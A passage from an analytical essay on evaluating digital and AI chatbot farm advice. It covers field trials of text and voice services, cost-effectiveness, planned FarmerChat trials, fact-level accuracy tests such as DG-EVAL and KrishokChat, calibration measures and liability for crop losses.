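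The formula can also be rearranged to give the smallest gain a trial can reliably detect. With about 800 Gujarati households receiving the service and 400 not, that gain is 11.6 percent, close to the 11.5 percent that Cole and Fernando report. Researchers can detect smaller gains without recruiting more households. Cole and Fernando pooled two seasons and adjusted for each household's village and earlier yield, and the uncertainty around their final estimate was about half of what the simple formula implies, a reduction that would otherwise require quadrupling the sample.

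Randomly assigning whole villages, rather than individual farmers, increases the sample a trial needs. Neighbours share weather, soil and pests, so the tenth farmer surveyed in a village adds less information than the first. The required number grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of farmers surveyed per village and ρ is the share of the variation in yields that lies between villages. If ρ is 0.1, surveying 30 farmers per village multiplies the sample by 3.9, to about 17,400 per group to detect the 4 percent gain. Surveying five multiplies it by only 1.4, to about 6,300. Village trials therefore tend to survey a few people in each of hundreds of villages.

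Profit is harder to measure than yield, because it varies more and requires a count of every bag of seed and day of labour. Cole and colleagues calculated before their Odisha trial that measuring profit precisely would take a survey about ten times larger. Fabregas and colleagues did not measure yields at all. A service as cheap as a few text messages can be worthwhile even if the gains are small, and they argue that a study able to detect such small gains would probably be prohibitively expensive.

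### What text and voice advice has done

The early trials seem to contradict one another. In *Impact of SMS-Based Agricultural Information on Indian Farmers* (2012), Fafchamps and Minten drew lots among 100 villages in the Indian state of Maharashtra to decide who would receive Reuters Market Light, a commercial text service with crop prices, weather and farming advice. The final sample was 933 farmers, according to *Improving Price Negotiations and Profits through SMS-based Agricultural Information*, a summary by the research network J-PAL. Farmers said the texts had influenced several decisions, but the researchers found no significant effect on the prices they received. One possible reason is that the weather forecasts did not stand out, since farmers got up to a hundred messages a month, according to Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather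 Information* (2025). In the same review, farmers changed what they did in five of six trials of weather forecasts, including one in Telangana where a monsoon forecast changed their planting and investment.

In Kenya, Casaburi and colleagues tied each text to a task, for example telling a grower that it was 12 weeks since planting and time to weed again. They randomly chose which of 354 fields, containing 2,327 plots, would get the messages. Plots in the messaged fields yielded 3.3 more tons of cane per hectare, the 8 percent gain already mentioned. The benefit went mainly to growers who had had no recent training and little contact with company staff. When the company ran the texts again, they had no significant effect on yields, according to Casaburi and Kremer (2017) in *Management Information Systems and Firm Performance*, who say they were still looking into why. *Harnessing ICT to Increase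 Agricultural Production* (2019), a later version of the original paper, reports both results in its abstract. Most likely, the texts produced a real but smaller gain that the first trial overstated by chance, though a change in the growers or the season could also explain the difference.

The Gujarat service was the most heavily used. After two years, nearly 90 percent of the households with access had called the line, 40 percent had asked a question, and the average household had spent seven hours on the service. Farmers bought more of the recommended inputs for cotton, by 0.13 standard deviations on a combined index, though Cole and Fernando advise caution because that result weakens once they allow for the number of outcomes they tested. There was strong evidence that spending on inputs rose, by about 8 percent, or 1,800 rupees (30 dollars). Cotton yields rose by an estimated 3 kilograms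 an acre, less than half a percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of 3.5 percent to a gain of 4.4 percent. The estimated effect on profit was also positive, but both estimates were too imprecise to show whether the extra spending paid off.

An estimate that imprecise could describe either a useful service or a useless one. In 2019 Fabregas, Kremer and Schilbach pooled the available trials of digital farm advice, including several of these, to get a firmer answer. Cole and Fernando report that the pooled trials showed an average yield gain of about 4 percent, with a 95 percent range from 0 to 8. The pool was small and the range includes zero, so the figure is only a reasonable first guess.

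Fabregas and colleagues later took the same approach with far more farmers. Between 2015 and 2019, three organisations in Kenya and Rwanda ran six text-message programmes covering 128,000 maize growers. All six recommended lime where soils were likely to be acid, and four also recommended particular fertilisers. Some farmers received one message and others received 28.

The researchers pooled the six and found that texts multiplied the odds of following a recommendation by 1.22, with a 95 percent range of 1.16 to 1.29. Odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who don't. If 10 farmers in 100 would buy lime anyway, the odds are 10 to 90, and multiplying them by 1.22 brings the number of buyers to about 12. The pooled effect measured in percentage points was also about 2.

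The estimates for lime varied between individual programmes, from an odds ratio of 0.87 in the smallest experiment, with 773 farmers, to 1.38 in one with nearly 4,900. Taken alone, the smallest experiment's estimate suggests that texts put farmers off lime, but its range of 0.53 to 1.42 easily included the pooled effect. A formal test could not rule out that all six programmes had the same effect on the odds. Measured in percentage points, the effects did differ by a point or two, which the researchers attribute largely to how common the inputs already were in each place.

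Several of their side experiments tested things that a chatbot is supposed to do better than a text message. Adding details about local soil to the messages did not lead more farmers to buy lime, and neither did adding a phone call from a field officer. When farmers could ask for a call, 13 percent did, and fewer than 1 percent of One Acre Fund's clients used its hotline. Repeating a message helped a little, up to two messages. The effect on purchases faded after a season unless the texts continued, which the researchers take as a sign that the texts worked partly by reminding farmers of a decision at the right moment. If so, a chatbot that waits for questions may do less than an unprompted reminder. But the lime texts answered a question the senders had chosen, and a farmer with a sick plant may value a reply to her own question far more.

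The Odisha trial tested voice advice on far more farmers than the Gujarat one. It used Ama Krushi, a free service that Precision Development built with the state government. The service sends weekly advice adjusted to crop, land type and local weather, and agronomists answer questions that farmers record. Cole and colleagues recruited 13,675 rice farmers in 2021 and 2022 and randomly assigned half to receive the service. In surveys of the farmers who joined in the first year, those with the service had 1.74 percent higher rice yields and 4.12 percent higher total harvests. The larger increase in total harvests suggests that they also harvested somewhat more land.

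They also asked about losses. Farmers with the service were about 10 percent less likely to lose more than half of their rice, according to Devex's *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive*, an article about the study. The benefit depended heavily on the weather. Where heavy rain had submerged fields, harvests were 9 percent higher with the service, and in areas with too little rain, the chance of a severe loss was 21 percent lower. The advice made no difference where rivers flooded suddenly early in the season. Many of these estimates by weather are imprecise. The satellite estimates, which covered all 13,675 farmers, showed a gain in the first year and none in the second.

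Three of the study's four researchers worked for Precision Development or sat on its board, which gives the satellite check some extra weight. The Gujarat team also had links to the service but was disappointed by its result, so independent measurement matters less there.

*Phygital extension drives climate-resilient smallholder transitions* (2026) reports the newest large trial, which covers 1,760 households in 160 villages in Uttar Pradesh. It compares an advisory app that farmers use themselves with one that a local agent uses for them, and with a mix of the two. Advice increased the use of less familiar practices, such as water-harvesting bunds, but had little effect on practices farmers already knew. The trial measured awareness and adoption, so it doesn't show whether the bunds were profitable.

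| Trial | Sample | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts, Maharashtra (Fafchamps and Minten) | 933 farmers, 100 villages | Price received | None significant |
| Texts, Kenyan sugar cane (Casaburi and colleagues) | 2,327 plots, 354 fields | Yield, company records | +8%; none significant in a repeat |
| Voice, Gujarat (Cole and Fernando) | 1,200 households, 40 villages | Cotton yield, farmers' reports | +0.5% (−3.5% to +4.4%) |
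| Texts, Kenya and Rwanda (Fabregas and colleagues) | 128,000 farmers, six experiments | Followed input advice, purchase records | +2 percentage points |
| Voice, Odisha (Cole and colleagues) | 13,675 farmers | Rice yield, farmers' reports | +1.7% |

### When a few cents is worth spending

Effects this small would not justify the cost of sending agronomists from farm to farm. Text messages cost so little that the same effects can make them worthwhile, as the lime experiments show.

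Fabregas and colleagues estimate that sending a farmer three messages about lime costs 3 cents, at a cent per text. Across the six experiments, farmers who received messages bought an average of 1.18 kilograms more lime than those who didn't. They use field experiments in the region to estimate that 10 kilograms of lime adds 2.10 dollars of profit, after the cost of the lime and the extra labour. The average gain is therefore 0.118 × 2.10, or about 25 cents per farmer, and each dollar spent returns about 8 dollars. If a large sender pays a tenth of a cent per text, the cost falls to 0.3 cents per farmer and each dollar returns about 83.

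Most farmers in this calculation gain nothing, because about 98 in 100 do what they would have done without the texts. The programme spends 1.50 dollars for each farmer who changes (3 cents per farmer texted, divided by 0.02). Fabregas and colleagues compare this with field days, where farmers meet to look at test plots. Field days raised lime use by 3.8 percentage points, nearly twice the effect of the texts, but cost 9 dollars per farmer. Even if only a fifth of that cost is attributed to lime, each additional lime user cost at least 38 dollars.

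The ratio is uncertain. The 95 percent range for extra lime runs from 0.10 to 2.27 kilograms. At the low end the gain is 2 cents, which is less than the 3 cents the texts cost, though seven times the cost of bulk texts. The profit per kilogram comes from experimental plots, where people tend to apply lime more carefully than a busy farmer does. The calculation also leaves out the cost of writing the messages, gathering the phone numbers and testing the soil. If these cost 100,000 dollars, a gain of about 25 cents per farmer would repay them only after some 400,000 farmers.

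The Gujarat service's advice led farmers to spend more on inputs. Cole and Fernando put the cost of the service at 10 dollars per farmer a year. They assumed a yield gain of 4 percent, the pooled estimate, which would bring in 77 dollars after the extra spending on inputs. By their figures, a farmer needs a yield gain of about 1.1 percent to recover the cost of the inputs and 1.5 percent to cover the service too. The trial's own estimate for cotton was under half a percent. The favourable result therefore depends on using the average from other trials, some of which tested different services on different crops.

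In Odisha, the Innovation Commission reports an average profit gain of 4.50 to 13 dollars per farmer, against a yearly cost of 76 cents when the service reached 1.4 million people, a return of 6 to 17 dollars per dollar spent. The cost fell below 20 cents as the service grew to 5 million, because a recorded message costs nearly the same to produce for one listener as for a million. The profit figures are imprecise, as Cole and colleagues acknowledge, but the gain would cover the 76-cent cost even if it were only a fifth of the lower estimate. The gain also comes mostly in bad seasons, so a cautious farmer would value it at more than its average amount.

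The same logic supports sending forecasts to farmers en masse. India's 2025 monsoon messages cost about 2.7 cents per farmer in total, according to the Innovation Commission, so an average benefit of 3 cents would justify them. Four trials that estimated the monetary value of forecasts found gains of 5 to 141 dollars per farmer, though they tested different forecasts in other places.

All of these ratios divide the gain by the cost of sending the advice, and they look best when wrong advice costs the farmer little, as with lime. Fabregas and colleagues estimate that farmers spent less than a dollar extra on it each, and that the recommended amounts carried minimal risk of harming the soil. Two of the programmes advised farmers to try it on a small area before buying more. About 90 percent of soil tests in these areas met the researchers' looser threshold for acidic soil, so few farmers received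 advice that didn't suit their land, and those who did lost a little money and some time. An agronomist had also approved each message before it went out to thousands of people. A chatbot writes a new answer each time without that check, and some farmers will ask it about herbicide, where a wrong answer could do more damage.

### The chatbot trials

Three trials of AI chatbots are running, and none has published results. Two of them test FarmerChat, which already has more than 1.6 million users.

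Abate and colleagues (2025) registered a trial, *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, in 600 villages of Nakuru County, Kenya, which is due to run until March 2027. A computer has assigned 150 villages to each of four groups. One group gets help installing the FarmerChat chatbot and advice on how to phrase questions, another gets a short video of a local farmer meant to raise people's ambitions, a third gets both, and the fourth gets neither. The researchers can compare the 300 villages that have the chatbot with the 300 that don't, and see whether the video changes how much farmers use the chatbot. The main outcomes are farmers' use of advice, knowledge, adoption of recommended practices, and capacity to make decisions. Yields, income, consumption and food security are secondary outcomes.

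The trial is planned to have 3,000 observations, five per village. Its public registration doesn't state the smallest gain it could detect, but the formula above gives a rough estimate. If each observation is one farmer, yields vary as much as cotton yields did in Gujarat, and a tenth of that variation lies between villages, the smallest yield gain the trial could reliably detect is about 8 percent. That is twice the pooled estimate for older services. Data from two seasons would allow it to detect smaller gains, but a finding of no significant effect on yields still wouldn't rule out a gain worth many times the cost of the chatbot.

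The plan for the Ethiopian trial states its limits more openly. *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026) is an entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans in advance. The trial covers 317 kebeles (the smallest administrative units) and about 2,600 farming households in the Oromia region, and ends in January 2028. Extension workers learn to use FarmerChat in one group of kebeles, learn to use it and sign up farmers in a second, and carry on as before in a third. This tests the chatbot as an aid to people who already advise farmers, which may be a safer use because someone with training sees the answer first.

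The researchers expect to detect a change in farm revenue only if it is at least 21,900 birr a year, or 21 percent of the average. No trial of text or voice advice has found an effect close to that size. Detecting a 4 percent change would require roughly 28 times as many kebeles and households. The trial is much better suited to measuring changes in practice, and could detect a rise in fertiliser use of 3.5 percentage points from a base of 45 percent.

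The third trial is a pilot with OCP, a Moroccan fertiliser producer. J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* describes a WhatsApp chatbot for Kenyan farmers and for "agripreneurs", local agents who supply them with inputs and advice. The chatbot answers questions about crops and also helps farmers and agents coordinate, for example by sending notifications. The pilot, which runs until January 2027, randomly assigns agents to this package or to business as usual, so it can't separate the effect of the advice from that of the coordination. The full trial that follows will add a group that gets only the advice. J-PAL's summary lists no outcomes. If the full trial measures purchases, as the lime experiments did, it will also need to measure yields or profits, because the agents supply fertiliser and their sales could rise because of either good advice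 or good marketing.

Neither FarmerChat registration lists crop losses among its outcomes. Losses will still lower average yields and incomes, but the averages won't show whether a few farmers lost everything. Cole and colleagues showed in Odisha that researchers can easily track severe losses by recording who lost more than half of the crop.

Asking farmers about harm would reveal a common one but probably miss a rare one. Suppose the chatbot's advice destroys the crop of one user in a thousand. Among 1,500 Kenyan farmers with access, we would expect one or two such cases, with a 22 percent chance of none (0.999^1500). If one farmer in ten loses most of a crop in an ordinary year, about 150 of them would do so without the chatbot, and chance alone would move that count by about a dozen either way. At FarmerChat's present size, the same error rate would destroy the crops of about 1,600 people.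 To find such cases, the researchers would have to interview farmers whose crops had failed and read what the chatbot had told them.

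## Third view: judge advice by whether it is right and its confidence is earned

Field trials take at least a season and can miss rare disasters. Machine-learning researchers question a chatbot before any farmer does and compare its answers with what experts know. An agronomist who read Wu's spraying plan would have caught the fomesafen mistake in a few minutes, before Wu lost any sesame.

Tests like this put no farmer at risk, and researchers can fill them with dangerous questions that farmers seldom ask. Researchers can also repeat the tests whenever a developer changes the software. *KrishokChat* (Reza, Nimi and Shahid, 2026) shows why repeating them matters. The researchers trained a small language model on official Bangladeshi farming advice. After one pass through the material, it gave the official chemical, dose and unit for 123 of 346 treatment questions. After a second pass it did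 so for none, although its scores for reading tables had improved. Part of the drop came from how the model wrote doses, since it still named about as many of the right chemicals. The researchers released the earlier version.

### Splitting an answer into facts

*Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) describes DG-EVAL, the method that Digital Green, the non-profit behind FarmerChat, uses to grade farm advice.

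To build an answer key, four specialists, each with 5 to 10 years of experience, corrected 11,966 chatbot answers to real farmers' questions from the Indian state of Bihar. A language model then broke the corrected answers into 110,723 individual facts, about nine per answer. For example, one sentence tells a rice grower to put 120 kilograms of urea on each hectare in two doses, 21 and 45 days after transplanting, when the soil is moist. That sentence contains five facts: the amount, the split, the two dates and the moisture.

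The chatbot's answer to a new question goes through the same process. A language model then looks for a match for each expert fact among the chatbot's facts. The wording can differ, so "three weeks" matches "21 days". But advice to apply urea after transplanting doesn't match any expert fact if it leaves out the dose and the date.

Recall is the share of the expert's facts that the chatbot included, and precision is the share of the chatbot's facts that appear in the expert's list. If the expert lists ten facts and the chatbot gives four, three of which match, recall is 30 percent and precision is 75 percent. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 43 percent. Neither recall nor precision is enough by itself. One small model, Llama 3 8B, reached 94 percent precision because it offered very few facts, and its recall was 13 percent.

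The last step is to look for contradictions, such as a conflicting dose or date, or a "do" where the expert wrote "do not". In one of Digital Green's examples, the expert recommends half a millilitre of the insecticide imidacloprid per litre of water, but the dose in the answer is five millilitres. Suggesting another method for the same job does not count as a contradiction.

Singh and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, before and after fine-tuning (further training on specialised examples). They used 1,197 questions that they had kept out of training.

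| GPT-4o mini | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 26.2% | 64.3% | 37.2% |
| Fine-tuned on 12,000 expert-checked examples | 50.3% | 53.3% | 51.8% |
| Fine-tuned on 130,000 examples, expert-checked and machine-generated | 43.8% | 66.2% | 52.7% |

Training on the experts' answers nearly doubled recall, but precision fell by 11 points. Singh and colleagues accept this because they think leaving out a dose or a safety precaution is riskier than adding something slightly inaccurate. That is reasonable when the addition is harmless, but Wu lost his crop because of something the chatbot added. Precision doesn't distinguish harmless additions from harmful ones. It also counts a true fact as an error if the expert didn't list it. The model trained on the larger mixture improved on both measures, so the loss of precision may be avoidable.

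The ranking also depends on the source used to check the answers. On FActScore, a general test that checks facts against Wikipedia, fine-tuning on the experts' answers lowered the score from 0.72 to 0.68. Singh and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia contains too little about farm practice for the test to detect the improvement, but they acknowledge that the model may also have started making claims that are harder to verify.

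Two reviewers independently scored a fifth of the checked answers. They agreed more than 90 percent of the time on quantities such as doses, and less often on matters such as timing or whether to use organic methods. The answer key is therefore most reliable on quantities, where an error can do the most damage. In a separate blind comparison, agronomists preferred the fine-tuned model's answer on 203 of 308 questions, or 66 percent. They could not declare a tie, and each read different questions, so their rate of agreement is unknown. Digital Green both builds the chatbot and wrote the test. Most of the models it compared date from 2023 to 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current models.

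### Why different tests give different verdicts

The Gates Foundation paid for five AI advisory services in Kenya and Bihar, including FarmerChat, in a programme run by the German development agency GIZ. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of questions from the programme. One, Digital Green's collection, held 5,000 checked question-and-answer pairs for Bihar by April 2025. The other has only 114 questions, which agronomists in Kenya and India wrote or picked from common questions among 28,896 that users had asked. The programme keeps this set private to keep it out of the training data of the models it is meant to test.

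The agronomists then rated several language models' answers to the 114 questions for correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and whether a farmer could act on them. They rated all the models highly, with no statistically significant differences between them. In DG-EVAL, by contrast, even the fine-tuned models missed about half of what the experts would have told the farmer. The two tests measure different things, so these results don't necessarily conflict. An agronomist can approve a sensible answer that is less complete than her own, while DG-EVAL deducts marks for every missing fact.

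The programme also struggled to write questions with one right answer. How much fertiliser to use depends on what grew on the plot before, how much the farmer has already applied and what she can afford. Without these details, several answers may be acceptable.

KrishokChat avoids some of this difficulty by taking its answers word for word from 284 official publications. Its four sets of questions contain 85,979 items. For the questions about treatments, the researchers recorded by hand every chemical the source named. A program then compares the model's answer with that record and classes it as correct, an omission, or a "hallucination", meaning it contains a chemical or dose that the source doesn't support. In one example, the official advice for rice blast, a fungal disease, is two grams of mancozeb per litre of water, but the model recommended five grams of a different fungicide.

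When the six models that Reza and colleagues tested answered from memory, the best, a Gemini 2.5 model from Google, was correct on 44 percent of the treatment questions and hallucinated on 16 percent. When the researchers gave it the official text with each question, it was correct on 52 percent and hallucinated on 5 percent. Even with the right text, all six models hallucinated on 4 to 7 percent of questions. Good documents will therefore probably not eliminate wrong doses from the many farm chatbots that look up trusted documents before they answer. The test is strict, however. A suitable fungicide counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't list it, and an answer can fail for naming an active ingredient instead of a product.

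Expert review of every answer is slow, so developers often use another language model to grade them. Collis and colleagues found that such a judge gave scores similar to the agronomists' overall, but its ratings of individual answers had only a low to medium correlation with theirs. In the Bengali tests, an AI judge gave the Gemini model's answers to general farming questions an average of 4.997 out of 5 for safety, although 37 percent of them contained figures that were not in the reference answer. Some of those figures may have been correct, but a judge that gives nearly every answer full marks doesn't help developers find the dangerous ones.

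Test questions also tend to be neater than real ones. Reza and colleagues collected 1,000 questions from interviews with farmers, Facebook groups and a farming website, and tested the models on 350 of them. Their fine-tuned model gave unsupported figures in 41 percent of its answers to these questions, compared with 20 percent for the general questions they constructed.

### How an average hides a lethal dose

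Two answers may each contain nine facts, eight of which match the expert's list. Both then have a precision of 89 percent, even if the ninth fact is a needless remark about irrigation in one answer and a recommendation to use ten times the safe dose of an insecticide in the other. Averaging over many answers hides the error further, since one lethal fact among 9,000 leaves 99.99 percent of them sound.

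One remedy is to weight errors by their severity. DG-EVAL counts two doses as a severe contradiction if their ranges don't overlap and a moderate one if they partly overlap. KrishokChat applies a similar scale to requests that a chatbot should decline. Asking for a chemical without having identified the pest is minor for most products and severe for restricted ones. If the weights reflect how much each mistake would harm a farmer, the score comes closer to decision value. But a service that ruins a few people can still get a good weighted average if it helps enough others.

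A stricter approach is to ban certain errors outright. Digital Green excludes from its training material any answer that recommends a banned pesticide or leaves out a required safety instruction. Under a similar rule, a finished chatbot would fail if it gave even one such answer, however good its others were.

Either approach requires many questions, because severe errors are rare. Singh and colleagues looked for contradictions in answers to 200 questions about pesticides. They found about six with the ordinary models and about three with the fine-tuned ones, after a second model rewrote the facts as conversational advice. If the two kinds of system were equally prone to error, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about half the time. No group had more than two cases of a dose over twice the recommended amount.

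An AI that makes no errors on 200 test questions could still have a true error rate as high as about 1.5 percent. In general, after n questions with no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. Showing that lethal answers occur less than once in a thousand questions would therefore take about 3,000 questions with no lethal answers. A test can concentrate on herbicides and insecticides, where the danger is greatest, but the result would then apply only to those questions.

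### What a wrong probability costs

No chatbot is always right, so a farmer also needs to know how far to trust a particular answer. A calibrated probability can tell her this. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, set out the theorem that if forecasts are perfectly calibrated, a person with no other information can do no better than to treat the stated probability as true, whatever decision she faces.

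The farmer in the cost-loss model loses 100 dollars if she sows early and a dry spell follows. Suppose a service puts the chance of a dry spell at 10 percent, but dry spells follow 30 percent of these forecasts. If she trusts the service, she waits only if waiting costs less than 10 dollars, when she should wait if it costs less than 30. This poor calibration changes the decision only for farmers whose cost-loss ratio is between 0.1 and 0.3. They sow early and lose 30 dollars on average, when they could have waited for less.

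| Cost of waiting | Choice at 10% | Choice at 30% | Average loss from trusting the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Wait | Wait | 0 |
| 11 | Sow | Wait | 19 |
| 20 | Sow | Wait | 10 |
| 29 | Sow | Wait | 1 |
| 50 | Sow | Sow | 0 |

The loss is 30 dollars minus the cost of waiting, so it approaches 20 dollars for farmers whose cost is just over 10. The average loss would be only 2 dollars if farmers' ratios were spread evenly from 0 to 1, but 15 dollars if they were all between 0.1 and 0.2. Announcing 30 percent when the true rate is 10 affects the same farmers, but it makes them wait needlessly, and those whose cost is just under 30 dollars lose most.

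### From calibration error to decision loss

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers group the forecasts by stated probability, find the gap between each probability and how often the event happened, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of forecasts in its group. In the dry-spell example the ECE is 0.20.

*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) shows that ECE can overstate the harm. In its example, a forecaster gives a 40 percent chance of rain on half the days and a 60 percent chance on the rest. It rains on 20 percent of the first group and 80 percent of the second, so the ECE is again 0.20. Yet someone who takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not loses nothing, because correcting the forecasts would not change what she does on any day.

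They propose the calibration decision loss, or CDL, instead. For a given decision, they measure how much the average payoff of a person who trusts the forecasts would rise if each stated probability were replaced by how often the event actually happens when that probability is given. The CDL is the largest such gain over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. It is zero only if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

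The CDL is 0.22 for the forecast of 10 percent when the true rate is 30 percent. The worst-affected person has a precaution that is worth 1 if the dry spell comes and costs 1/9 if it doesn't. At 10 percent she is indifferent, since 0.1 × 1 equals 0.9 × 1/9, so a slightly higher cost makes her skip it. At the true rate the precaution is worth 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1/9, or 0.22, which she loses by skipping it. Her loss is slightly larger than that of the worst-affected sowing farmer, who loses up to 0.20 of the sum at stake.

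The CDL always lies between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE, and Gopalan and Hu give examples near both ends. Suppose a forecaster always announces 50 percent when the true rate is 55. The ECE is 0.05 and the CDL is 0.10, because a person whose threshold is just above 50 percent makes the wrong choice every time. If his forecasts instead range widely and each is 5 points too high, the ECE is still 0.05, but the CDL is only about 0.0026. A given person then chooses wrongly only when the forecast falls within 5 points above her threshold, which happens about one time in twenty, and the mistake is usually small.

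This makes the CDL useful to a service that doesn't know its users' costs. If the best and worst outcomes of a decision differ by 100 dollars, a CDL of 0.02 means that users who take the probabilities at face value lose at most 2 dollars per decision, on average, by doing so. Like any measure of calibration, the CDL does not show whether the forecasts are informative.

### Decision calibration and its refinements

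A service that knows which decisions its users face can aim for decision calibration, which is less demanding than full calibration. Forecasts are decision-calibrated for a group of people if the average loss each person would calculate from the stated probabilities equals her actual average loss, whether she follows her own decision rule or that of anyone else in the group. For a farmer who acts when the forecast is above a threshold, the average forecast must match how often the event happens, both over the occasions when the forecast is above her threshold and over those when it is below.

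Suppose a service announces 5 percent in half of all years and 15 percent in the other half, while the true chance is always 10 percent. Neither number is calibrated. But a farmer whose threshold is 20 percent sows every year, and over those years the average forecast and the true rate are both 10 percent. The forecasts are therefore decision-calibrated for her. They are not decision-calibrated for a neighbour whose threshold is 8 percent, because he sows in the years when the forecast is 5 percent, although the true chance is above his threshold and he should wait.

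Decision calibration also detects errors that don't change what anyone does. If the service announces 10 percent and the true rate is 30 percent, a farmer who would lose 50 dollars by waiting is right to sow either way. But she expects to lose 10 dollars a year and loses 30, so she may borrow too much or go without insurance she needs.

Testing any of this requires past forecasts, but Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, show that no finite record of them gives a reliable estimate of the CDL. A forecaster who announces 41.3 percent one day and 52.8 percent the next may never use the same number twice. Each number is then tested against a single event, which either happened or didn't, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster looks badly calibrated. In the paper's example, the measured loss is at least one-ninth however long the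 record is.

They solve this by having users round the probability before acting on it, so that many occasions fall into the same band. A simple version uses about ten bands for 1,000 forecasts, and cutting the error of the estimate by a factor of ten takes a thousand times as many forecasts. They also propose a new measure, a soft-binned form of the CDL, which converges faster.

Rewarding a forecaster for a good calibration score can also encourage him to lie. If he has announced 50 percent on ten days and it rained on only four, he can improve his record by announcing 50 percent on a day when he is certain it will rain. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, prove that no measure can protect every user, treat honest forecasts of a fair coin as good ones, and always reward honesty all at once. The conflict largely disappears if the true probabilities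 include a little random noise and the measure is their "step calibration", computed on random subsets of the record. For each threshold, step calibration compares the number of events that occurred when the forecast was at or below it with the number those forecasts implied, and it reports the largest gap.

A chatbot can also be well calibrated across all users but poorly calibrated for a few. Suppose it says it is 90 percent sure of each of 10,000 answers, and it is right on 94 percent of 9,000 questions about rice but only 54 percent of 1,000 questions about sesame. It is right 90 percent of the time overall, so it passes the test, even though sesame growers get advice that is far less reliable than stated. Gopalan and Hu describe a stronger standard, multicalibration, which requires the probabilities to hold within each of many chosen groups, though someone still has to think of including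 sesame questions as a group.

### When a chatbot should not answer

A calibrated probability of being right can also tell a developer when the chatbot should answer at all. Suppose a correct answer gains the farmer B and a wrong one costs her K, both compared with what she would have done without it. If the answer has a chance p of being right, it is worth p × B − (1 − p) × K on average. This is positive only when

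p > K / (B + K)

If a correct answer saves a farmer 10 dollars and a wrong one destroys 100 dollars of crop, the chatbot should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds 100/110, or 91 percent. If a wrong answer would cost only 10 dollars, 50 percent is enough. If it would cost 1,000, the threshold rises to 99 percent. It therefore makes little sense to require the same accuracy for every question. A chatbot can reasonably offer a fairly uncertain suggestion about compost but should withhold an equally uncertain one about herbicide.

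The rule fails if the confidence is miscalibrated. If a chatbot gives its answer a 95 percent chance of being right, the answer's expected value at that confidence is 4.50 dollars. But if such answers are right only 80 percent of the time, each one costs the farmer 12 dollars on average.

The AI can also ask for more information. Suppose a farmer writes that her leaves are turning yellow, without naming the crop, and the best guess has an 80 percent chance of being right. Answering would lose her 12 dollars on average. If knowing the crop raises the chance to 97 percent, the answer would gain her 6.70 dollars on average, so asking is worthwhile unless the trouble of replying outweighs that gain.

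KrishokChat ranks six details by how well they distinguish between possible diagnoses, with the crop first and the chemicals already used last. That order makes sense for naming a disease, but it doesn't account for the harm a mistake could do. The herbicide fomesafen can linger in the soil, so a chatbot should ask about past chemicals early when a farmer wants to know what to plant next.

### Do chatbots know when they might be wrong?

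None of these three farm tests asked the chatbots how sure they were, so they don't show whether the chatbots' stated confidence would be calibrated. They do show how the models behaved when they had good reason to hold back. In KrishokChat's treatment questions, an answer that left out the recommended chemical counted as an omission, not an error. Excluding omissions gives the share of the remaining answers that were correct.

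| Model | Right when it committed, from memory | Right when it committed, with the official text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 73% | 91% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 80% | 93% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 85% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87% | 90% |
| KrishokChat-4B (fine-tuned) | 80% | 85% |

Under the 91 percent rule, none of the models should have answered from memory. With the official text, Gemma would pass and Gemini would barely pass. None comes close to 99 percent. These figures are probably too harsh, because many of the answers the test counts as hallucinations would not have ruined a crop. They are also averages, and a model with well-calibrated confidence could do better by answering only the questions it was likely to get right.

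Some models also gave bolder answers when they had the text. Llama gave a definite answer to 14 percent of the questions from memory and 36 percent with the text, but its definite answers were right slightly less often with the text. On general farming questions, Qwen gave unsupported figures in 11 percent of its answers from memory and 21 percent with the text.

Reza and colleagues also wrote questions that a careful adviser would decline or answer with a clarifying question, and tested the models on 323 of them. GPT-OSS-120B did best, responding appropriately to 24 percent. It refused 37 percent of the requests it should have refused and asked for the missing detail in 21 percent of the cases where it should have. Llama responded appropriately to 3 percent.

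Fine-tuning made this worse. The researchers' model, trained on thousands of official answers, held back properly on one of 323 questions. They think it learned always to answer because every training example contained an answer, but they did not test this by adding examples of refusals. Singh and colleagues did not measure whether their fine-tuning had the same effect, but they recommend that a deployed system flag uncertain answers and pass them to an expert.

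Measuring stated confidence directly would be straightforward. Developers could have the chatbot attach a probability to each answer, ask agronomists to mark the answers without seeing the probabilities, and compare the two. It would take about 200 marked answers to tell whether a chatbot that gives its answers a 91 percent probability of being right is right only 85 percent of the time. Each crop or type of question where the chatbot might be overconfident would need another 200 or so.

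## Fourth view: judge advice by whom it hurts and who must pay

Some wrong answers will reach farmers however well developers test a chatbot, and lawyers start with the person who bears the loss. On the fourth view, a service is unacceptable if the few people it ruins have nobody to claim compensation from, even if it improves the average decision, raises average yields in a trial and scores well for accuracy.

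### Why someone should have to answer

The argument is that a provider can bear losses from bad advice more easily than a farmer can. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, and each year its advice destroys a 500-dollar crop for one user in a thousand. Fully compensating those users would cost the provider 500,000 dollars, or 50 cents per user. The provider can plan for that expense, but 500 dollars may be most of a farmer's income for the year.

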